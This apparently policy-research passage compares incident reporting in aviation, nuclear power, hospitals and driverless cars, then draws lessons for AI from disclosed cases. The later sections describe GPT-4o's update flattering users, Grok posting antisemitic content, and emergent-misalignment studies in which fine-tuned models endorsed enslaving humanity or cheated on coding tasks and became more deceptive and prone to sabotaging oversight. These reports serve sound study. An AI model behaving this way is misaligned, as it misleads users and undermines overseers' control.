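Investigators also need good records, which they had at Three Mile Island partly by luck. Babcock & Wilcox had installed a data recorder during the plant's startup and never removed it. The recorder preserved much of what investigators needed to reconstruct the accident, though the NRC didn't require plants to have one.

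The nuclear industry already had plenty of reports, so the NRC mainly had to get better at analysing them. It created an office to study operating experience. The President's Commission had also called for substantial penalties for owners who failed to report safety information, as the NRC noted in its later review of the commission's recommendations.

Staff from the NRC's different offices discussed potentially significant events at weekly briefings and asked for further analysis where they thought it necessary. Researchers also went through the event reports systematically to identify "precursors", events that could have been a step towards severe damage to a reactor core. According to the NRC, other researchers could then use these findings to estimate the risk of an accident. This is a good use of near misses because it measures how close an event came to disaster rather than how much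 harm it did. By that standard, Davis-Besse would have looked serious even though nobody was hurt.

In 1998, NRC staff planned to break up the analysis office and move its work elsewhere in the agency. The NRC (1998) called it vital to keep a systematic process for collecting, evaluating and passing on operating experience. Cost-saving cuts like this are probably a recurring danger, because when such an office succeeds, there are no accidents to show why it is needed.

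US power companies also set up their own body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons among its members, mostly out of public view. The companies had a strong reason to help each other, because an accident at one plant could damage confidence in all of them. That shared interest makes it easier for competitors to be frank with each other, but the public can't check much of the result.

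### How much did reporting help?

CALLBACK claims that ASRS has saved lives "without any doubt". The claim is very likely true, but the bulletin supports it with counts of reports, alerts and searches, which measure how busy the system was. None of the official accounts of these reforms isolates the effect of reporting on accidents.

Crashes into terrain have become rarer, but nobody can tell from the accident rate how much the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed, because many other things changed too. According to the FAA, the rate of these crashes fell from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in every 20 million. The FAA says ground-proximity warning systems helped, and calls the requirement to install them the most significant action to follow the TWA crash. Early versions measured an aircraft's height above the ground and warned the crew if the ground was approaching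 too fast. The FAA also changed what controllers had to tell pilots and clarified pilots' own responsibilities, and approach charts became clearer.

People don't always need to understand a failure to prevent the harm. The ground-proximity warning system works whether the crew has misread a chart, misheard the controller or set an instrument wrongly, so it can protect them from a confusion that nobody has reported. Reporting still helps, because somebody has to notice when the system itself goes wrong. One ASRS alert in 1996 concerned unnecessary ground-proximity warnings near a California airport. Pilots who hear enough false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

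For nuclear power, accident counts are even less informative. US plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year), and no US power reactor has had a comparable accident since. If the country had kept the 72 reactors it had in 1979, it would have added about 3,400 reactor-years by 2026. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident in those 3,800 reactor-years would have had about a one in ten chance of happening in the first 400. The risk probably did fall, but better training, clearer procedures and redesigned control rooms could each explain part of the improvement.

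Near misses are more common than accidents, so they should give a clearer picture of safety. But the number of voluntary reports also rises when people become more willing to file them. A more convincing test would compare how often a particular hazard recurred among crews or plants that had received a warning about it and those that hadn't.

The argument for incident reporting therefore rests mostly on individual cases. In these cases, specific people lacked specific information that others had, and it is easy to see how that information could have changed what they did. This is good evidence that sharing warnings can prevent accidents, but we can't tell from it how often it does.

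### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, decades after the US had built its incident reporting systems. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, but left it out of the pilots' manuals. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off the software and the pilots lost control.

Better disclosure could have helped before the first crash, since pilots would at least have known that the software existed. After the crash, pilots did know about it, and the FAA ordered airlines to give them instructions for dealing with the malfunction. But the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix, even though it had estimated in an internal risk assessment that, without a fix, more fatal crashes would follow over the life of the fleet.

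The regulator already had a report of the failure, a good idea of the cause, a forecast of further deaths and the power to ground the aircraft, so more information would probably have made little difference. Without a decision to act, the information it had did not prevent the second crash, just as earlier complaints about "cleared for the approach" had not prevented the loss of TWA 514.

Publishing the risk assessment might have made a difference, because others besides the FAA could have acted. Airlines could have parked their 737 MAX aircraft, pilots could have refused to fly them, and other countries could have closed their airspace to them. After the second crash, several foreign regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did.

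## How well do reporting systems work for medicine and cars?

Doctors know roughly how often most illnesses occur anyway, so they can check a suspected harm from a vaccine by comparing the number of cases reported after vaccination with the number they would expect by chance. Aviation and nuclear investigators mostly can't make this kind of check. Health officials have used it to find harms that trials had missed. However, US hospitals fail to record about half of the harm their patients suffer, and the US car regulator once held reports of a deadly defect without recognising it. The closest precedent for AI is a US order that makes companies report crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance software, and it also has a mixed record.

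### Telling a side effect from a coincidence

Drug trials are too small to catch very rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000 and a trial gives the drug to 20,000 people, there is only an 18% chance that anyone in the trial will have it. Once 10 million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had the side effect. The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests a model on 20,000 conversations and then releases it for use in millions more.

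In 1999, US doctors reported a kind of bowel obstruction in babies who had recently received a new vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a government database that anyone can submit to. The same obstruction had occurred in the vaccine's trials, but in too few babies to rule out chance. Officials suspended the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it after further studies supported the link.

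During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after a handful of the millions of people who had received it developed an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. The pause gave experts time to review the cases and let officials warn doctors that a standard treatment for clots could make this kind worse.

A baby who falls ill a week after a vaccination might have fallen ill anyway. Investigators therefore estimate how many cases they would see if the vaccine did not cause the illness. They multiply the number of people vaccinated by the usual rate of the illness over the same period.

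A few extra cases of an illness after vaccination are stronger evidence of a problem when the illness is rare. Suppose that an illness normally strikes 10 babies in every million each week (an invented figure). If a million babies receive a vaccine, about 10 will fall ill in the following week by coincidence. Thirteen cases would be little cause for alarm, because chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in five. If the illness normally strikes only one baby in 10 million each week, the expected number among the vaccinated babies is 0.1. Three cases would then be alarming, because chance would produce three or more only about once in 6,500 times.

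Missing reports can hide a real increase in this comparison. If 10 cases of the common illness are expected and doctors report only a third of cases, 10 reports represent about 30 cases, three times the expected number. So a count near the expected number doesn't show that the vaccine is safe, although a count far above it is a warning. Publicity can inflate the count, because doctors report more cases of an illness once they have read about it. Officials therefore treat an excess as a reason to do a better study.

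Outsiders can help with those studies. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI could borrow from existing reporting systems, describes a partnership between academics and regulators that began investigating individual drug reactions in 1998. The partnership identified harms from cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed. According to the project's own researchers, it did so faster than the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did alone.

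### Harm that nobody records

All this depends on someone seeing an illness as possible harm and reporting it. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, measured how often hospitals do so. Its inspectors identified cases of harm among Medicare patients for themselves, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them. (Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for people over 65.)

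HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of events that harmed patients. Every hospital reviewed had such a system, and administrators said they relied on it heavily. According to the administrators, staff had not seen 61% of all the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

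Administrators may prefer to say that staff misunderstood the rules rather than that they hid mistakes. But if the administrators' explanation is even roughly right, the kind of confidentiality that encouraged pilots to report would have fixed only a small part of the problem, because a promise not to punish people doesn't help if they don't think there is anything to report.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018, and published the results in 2025 in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. The hospitals had missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. The newer study also counted events as captured if hospitals had picked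 them up through other kinds of monitoring, so the large apparent improvement on 2012 may not mean that staff have become much better at reporting.

Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. For another 18%, recording such events wasn't the hospital's standard practice.

Hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and fewer still led to safety improvements. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined reporting to outside authorities, including CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Of the 94 events that hospitals had recorded, federal or state rules required them to report 15. They reported five, so a regulator who relied on those reports would have known about five of the 266 events.

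The inspectors blamed narrow definitions of harm for many of the gaps. This is in tension with the usual advice for AI, which is to start with a small, tightly defined set of harms. Gailmard and colleagues repeat this advice from the California report, though they would let people report lesser harms voluntarily.

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports small enough to read, but it also leads people to overlook failures that fall outside it, which is a particular problem for failures that nobody predicted. The FDA's way of sorting reports suggests a compromise. As Gailmard and colleagues explain, the agency considers how serious an event was, whether the product caused it, and whether anyone had documented such an event before. An AI rule could require developers to report a less serious failure only if they had not seen that kind before.

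### Reports that nobody could see or understand

For years, the FDA let some medical device makers report malfunctions outside its public database, and it stopped only after journalists exposed the practice. A surgeon who looked up a surgical stapler there could have seen a small fraction of the reported problems and concluded that the stapler was safe. A public database with missing reports may be worse than none, because people trust it without knowing about the gap.

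The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, had the opposite problem with General Motors. Under an early-warning system that Congress created in 2000, carmakers send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries and possible defects. NHTSA therefore had data on General Motors cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine would then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

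NHTSA staff noticed the airbag failures but decided against a formal investigation. They didn't understand that the position of the ignition switch could disable the airbags, so they didn't connect the two problems. General Motors had more of the relevant information and also took years to recall the cars. As at Three Mile Island, more reports of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because somebody needed to know how the parts of the car affected each other.

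### Crash reports for self-driving software

In 2021, NHTSA took a more direct approach by ordering companies to report crashes in which automated driving software was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The order covers driver assistance that can steer and control speed at the same time while a human supervises (Level 2, in the industry's terms). It also covers self-driving systems that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions (Levels 3 to 5).

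The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. It sets different duties for the two kinds of software:

| What happened | Driver assistance | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
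| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month, if no other vehicle was involved or the self-driving car hit something |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

Two features of the order suit unpredicted failures well. First, the company must report what happened whether or not it knows why. Second, an allegation is enough to start the reporting deadline. A company has "notice" of a crash if it learns about it from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The order also counts an event as a crash if the car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly.

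The 2025 amendment removed a requirement to report some crashes within one day. Companies also no longer have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report, or duplicate reports about the same crash. These changes probably do little harm. A delay of a few days matters much less than missing reports, as the earlier pooling example showed.

Reporting also takes fairly little work. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that 110 companies would file 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking engineers, managers and lawyers about two hours in total. That adds up to 19,208 hours, or about what ten people work in a year. Some commenters disputed the estimates, but even five times as many hours would be a small amount of work for the whole industry.

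Reading the reports takes more work. NHTSA would receive about 26 a day, three times as many as the nuclear regulator received before Three Mile Island. NHTSA says reports about driver assistance alone have informed "numerous" investigations. According to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, by late 2024 the agency had used the data in investigations of crashes involving six companies. This suggests the reports are useful, but it doesn't show how many crashes the investigations prevented.

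### What the reports leave out

Near misses are the most obvious gap in crash reporting. The Tesla that failed to stop for a train in August 2026 caused no reportable crash because its driver braked in time. In May 2026, NHTSA had rejected a request to require reports of near misses because this would make reporting more burdensome. The agency can still learn about near misses from complaints and the press, and it can open an investigation without a crash.

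The same gap exists when driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes how NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares and smoke. A patient could die because a car blocked an ambulance, but the order wouldn't require anyone to report the incident unless it led to a collision.

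NHTSA also refused to require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. The agency calls its order an "early-warning mechanism" and says the data isn't meant for comparing companies. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for spotting defects, but the public still uses the data to make misleading comparisons between companies. Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by then. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla has more cars on the road with this technology and collects more crash data from them as they drive.

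This gives companies a reason to collect less data about their cars, because a company that hears about fewer crashes will report fewer and look safer. NHTSA's broad definition of notice helps more with serious crashes, which usually lead to a police report or a lawsuit, than with minor ones.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report from the public:

- the name or version of the automation software
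- whether the car was operating in conditions the software was designed for
- the written account of what happened

Without these details, outsiders can see that a crash happened but often can't tell which software was involved or why the car behaved as it did. The regulator can read all the details, but it may miss something that researchers and journalists might have noticed if they could read them too.

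*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) reported that two Teslas with driver assistance switched on were standing still in live traffic lanes when they were involved in fatal crashes, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stopped. If the software sometimes stops cars for no good reason, the earliest evidence would probably be minor collisions from behind. Companies don't have to report such collisions for driver assistance, so outsiders would see neither the early cases nor the explanation for the fatal ones.

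Tesla's robotaxis show how much the written accounts in crash reports matter. Early in 2026, news organisations could count the robotaxis' crashes in NHTSA's data, as CBS News did in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). The written accounts became public later that year, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour.

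Remote drivers crashed the cars in those two cases, so blaming the software would have been wrong. Tesla had withheld information that partly cleared its software, though it may not have wanted to publicize that its cars needed remote drivers or that those drivers had crashed them. Basic labels can also be unreliable. NHTSA found that some companies had classified driver assistance as self-driving software in earlier reports, and vice versa.

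### Cruise

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to move the car out of traffic. This manoeuvre, designed as a safety measure, made the woman's injuries worse, which the developers had not predicted.

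Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. This omission made the reports almost useless for improving the software. Another driver had caused the first impact, and a careful human in the Cruise car's position might have hit the woman too. Other developers needed to know about the dragging because their cars might also have been programmed to pull over after a crash.

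The car had recorded video, and regulators eventually learned what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise updated the software in its whole fleet and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The fines alone would not have deterred a large carmaker. NHTSA's order allows penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, so the $1.5 million penalty was about 1% of the maximum. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't run its driverless service in California without them.

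Those permits came from a state regulator. In May 2026, NHTSA said it wanted to replace the "onerous patchwork" of state rules on automated vehicles with a federal framework. A single set of forms would save companies work, but the Cruise case suggests that a second regulator with its own powers is useful when a company misleads the first.

NHTSA has also declined to require independent checks of the reports, arguing that verification would delay them and that it already compares them with police reports, complaints and news coverage. This is a good reason to accept unverified first reports, but a weaker reason not to check a sample of them later.

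### The order in 2026

Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his transition team recommended repealing the order and called the data collection "excessive". NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it. The amended order is set to last three years from April 2025.

NHTSA's power to require crash reports depends on an approval that expires. A US agency needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to collect information like this, and without a valid approval number nobody has to respond. NHTSA's approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In March 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it would ask to extend a current approval, but by May it was asking to reinstate a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. A company accused of failing to report a crash during such a gap might have had a defence.

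NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It had announced that it would publish a proposal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but was still planning one in May 2026.

Companies still seem to be reporting. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a report that a self-driving Tesla hit a pothole in Dallas in September 2026 at about 29 miles per hour, and that a passenger said they had sought medical care. People are unlikely to learn much from this incident, but a system that collects a passenger's unverified complaint about a pothole has a fair chance of also collecting reports of more unusual incidents.

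NHTSA is developing tests of how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, 2026). Such tests could check that cars stop for school buses and slow down in construction zones, where Waymo, Google's sister company, has had trouble. Before October 2023, they probably would not have checked whether a car pulls over with a pedestrian underneath it. Regulators can learn from the reports which tests to add.

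### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

AI has an advantage over most of these industries because copies of a program share the same flaw, and a company can correct them all. Pilots who hear about another crew's mistake still have to remember the lesson at the right moment. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars because their software caused collisions with chains, gates and other barriers. A good report of one such crash could, in principle, help protect passengers in every car in the fleet.

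The same is true of warnings to other companies. In 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began telling organisations about weaknesses in their computer systems. Gailmard and colleagues write that it has warned more than 7,600 organisations, which have dealt with more than 3 million weaknesses as a result. Some of them would probably have acted without a warning. It is still encouraging that an agency can reach thousands of organisations, given that the nuclear regulator failed to pass on one important warning to the owners of a few dozen plants.

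But AI models change quickly. A vaccine stays much the same from the first dose to the last, so evidence about it accumulates. If a developer replaces its model every few months, reports about the old version stop coming in, and nobody knows how many of the existing reports apply to the new one. The hospital inspectors took about seven years to publish results on patients discharged in 2018. A study of an AI model that took that long would describe a product almost nobody still used.

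Reports about an old model would still have some value, because developers often build a new model with similar data and methods. But someone has to test the new model for the reported failures to find out whether it has the same flaw.

Of medicine's tools, the comparison of observed and expected cases is the hardest to apply to AI. Investigators need a clearly defined illness, a date of exposure, the number of people exposed, and the usual rate of the illness. With a vaccine, they usually have all four. If someone becomes depressed after talking to a chatbot for months, there is no obvious date of exposure, the illness is common, and many other things could have caused it. These difficulties would remain even if developers published full usage figures.

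AI failures resemble hospital errors more than plane crashes because the harm can be hard to recognize. Hospital patients are already ill, so staff can easily mistake harm from treatment for the course of the disease. Similarly, people who ask an AI system for medical, legal or emotional help often already have a problem, and if it gets worse, they and the developer may not suspect the advice. Aviation-style reporting should therefore work much better for an AI agent that breaks into a computer than for a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to a million people.

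Developers could partly make up for this by giving two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what happens, or by looking for a jump in complaints after an update. Neither method requires knowing the usual rate of the harm. But the developer has to choose an outcome to measure, so these comparisons could still miss a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

The cause of a failure is harder to trace in an AI system than in a car with a broken part. Engineers could remove General Motors' ignition switch and measure how easily it turned, and they still took years to connect the switch with the deaths. No one can take out the part of a language model that gave bad advice. However, officials stopped using the rotavirus vaccine without knowing how it caused bowel obstruction, and a developer can likewise withdraw a model without knowing why it failed.

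Investigators can rerun an AI failure many times, changing one detail at a time, which doctors can't do with an illness. But investigators usually depend on the developer for the original input and for access to the version of the model that failed.

Relying on developers' own reports is a serious weakness, because the developer may hold nearly all the evidence after an AI failure. A car crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and a police report, which is partly why NHTSA doesn't have to verify every account. Officials who only read AI developers' reports would have no way to know whether they covered 14% of serious failures or 90%.

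The hospital inspectors avoided this problem by looking for harm themselves and then checking how much of it the hospitals had recorded. Inspectors could do the same for AI by examining a random sample of conversations or agent activity, with safeguards for users' privacy, and comparing the failures they found with the developer's own records. They would still miss very rare failures, because a sample, like a trial, can be too small to include them.

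## Has disclosure of training and test results helped explain surprising model behaviour?

Since 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published explanations of strange behaviour in their own models. Users usually noticed the behaviour first, and the company then traced the cause using records that outsiders could not see. Outsiders learned the cause from these accounts, but they rarely had enough information to find it themselves or to check that the company was right. They were much better able to investigate emergent misalignment, an odd effect of training that researchers reported in 2025, because they could examine the training data and repeat the experiment.

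### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Within days, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause of the model's sycophancy. It was natural to suspect the system prompt, because it was the part of the update that people outside the company could see.

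OpenAI edited the prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started going back to the previous model. On Tuesday it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called the explanation "relatively thin".

On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that each favour a different quality in an answer. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. It blamed the training and didn't mention the prompt as a cause, so outsiders had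 probably been wrong to look for the cause there.

OpenAI's diagnosis was plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it. To find the cause themselves, outsiders would have needed to know which signals OpenAI used, how much weight each one carried, and how the model behaved without each change. They had none of this information, and even OpenAI's second account doesn't give the weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an "early assessment" and described no experiment in which it had retrained the model without the ratings.

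The account reveals more about the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but its scores looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage flattery.

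Publishing the test results beforehand would therefore have reassured people. A list of the tests might have been more useful, because a reader could have compared it with the published rules and asked why none of them measured flattery. But OpenAI wrote system cards only for big launches, and it hadn't announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. A law that required a system card only for each new model would not have covered the update either.

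### Grok's abusive posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone on X could see the posts and tell that they came from Grok without any special information.

xAI explained itself late that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. Outdated code had made Grok "susceptible" to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* was more specific: an old instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts. xAI said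 the underlying language model wasn't the cause, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

xAI had made a similar promise earlier in 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in conversations. X users also spotted that problem first, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

A published prompt is useful because anyone who can run the model with their own prompt can remove a suspicious line and see whether the answers change. However, the new prompt alone isn't enough to test what xAI claimed about the old one. Investigators would need the old instruction, the posts Grok had read and the same version of the model. The test would be worth doing because, according to xAI's explanation, the model was not to blame. A model with different training might have refused to imitate extremists even when told to match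 their tone.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. None of the faults came from training, but users can't tell from a bad answer whether training caused it.

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic shared out the work made it much more common. The share reached 16% in the worst hour. Users who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.
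- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- **A compiler bug.** From about the same date, a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes made the model ignore the most likely next word.

Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Users who submitted bad conversations therefore gave engineers evidence they might not otherwise have seen, and Anthropic says these examples helped it isolate the faults.

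Users couldn't have found the causes themselves, because they had neither the server logs nor the dates of Anthropic's changes. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, but its customers had no way to rule that out while they waited for an explanation.

Anthropic shared enough about the compiler bug for others to work on it. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug, and Anthropic exposed it by removing the workaround. It then gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the error and worked with them on a fix. The public account also includes code that reproduces the problem, so other companies using the same chips can check whether they are affected.

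### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure they had found by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of requests for code, answered with code that contained security flaws.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humanity. On one set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

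The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither produced the effect. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain it, and the code's apparent purpose seems to matter.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). A company that published only the 20% figure would have given a very different impression of the same model than one that published only the 6% figure.

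OpenAI reproduced the effect within four months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used Betley's test questions and coding requests, then extended the experiment to bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on bad advice in any of these subjects made the model misbehave more broadly. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

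They then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and strengthened each in turn. Ten had an especially strong influence on misbehaviour. Strengthening the most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change with it.

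Only OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o, because nobody else had access to the model's internals. Other groups used open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work by Soligo and others, who found similar internal patterns in separately fine-tuned models and suppressed the misbehaviour across models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for an earlier cause of the misbehaviour. They found features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models, and could make a well-behaved model misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents from a public collection of training text for the sources of these features, and found recurring stories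 about villains and domination. So the models may have learned these characters from ordinary human writing before anyone fine-tuned them.

Each of these groups relied on material that others had released:

| When | Who | What they could take from others | What only they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Betley's test questions and coding requests | The inside of GPT-4o and some of its training text |
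| May 2026 | Schreiber and Goldstein | Betley's training settings and 12 open models | Nothing essential |
| August 2026 | Vetter and colleagues | The "persona" explanation, four open models and a public training collection | Nothing essential |

Later groups also corrected some of the early claims. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models, both very large. The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. Any company that fine-tunes models can do the same without examining their internals, provided it saves and tests intermediate versions.

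The remedy in Wang and colleagues' paper, a further round of training on about 200 harmless examples, may be less reliable than it seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other experiments, but much of it came from a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers corrected for length, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explaining the effect through human-like personas and calls for an account of how models generalise from their training data. Researchers still dispute the cause after more than a year and a half, but they can test each other's claims.

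This is the best evidence that openness helps people explain surprising behaviour, but it is an unusually easy case because the researchers who discovered the effect had chosen the training data themselves and knew from the start which change had caused it. After a real failure, outsiders have to find the cause in a company's private training process. The effect may also be weaker in realistic conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

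### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins through their training. After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check, which found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out a few months later and the mentions became more frequent.

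The best clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers the model had given to the same task during training, some that mentioned goblins or gremlins and some that did not. The reward meant to encourage nerdiness tended to score answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

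OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other answers. Some of the model's answers then went into the training data for later models, which made the habit harder to remove. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI understood the problem, so OpenAI had to tell its coding tool, Codex, not to talk about goblins.

Users could have done part of this investigation by asking the same questions with Nerdy switched on and off and counting the mentions of creatures. They couldn't have connected the habit to a reward, because only OpenAI had the scores and the training answers. On 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the researcher Ethan Mollick pointed out the goblin line in the Codex prompt, in a post that Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reproduces. He guessed from the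 line that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, but the prompt didn't explain why.

The goblin habit was harmless, but a reward could spread a dangerous one in the same way. Other developers now know to check whether a reward meant for one setting is changing the model's behaviour in others.

### Reasoning that the graders saw

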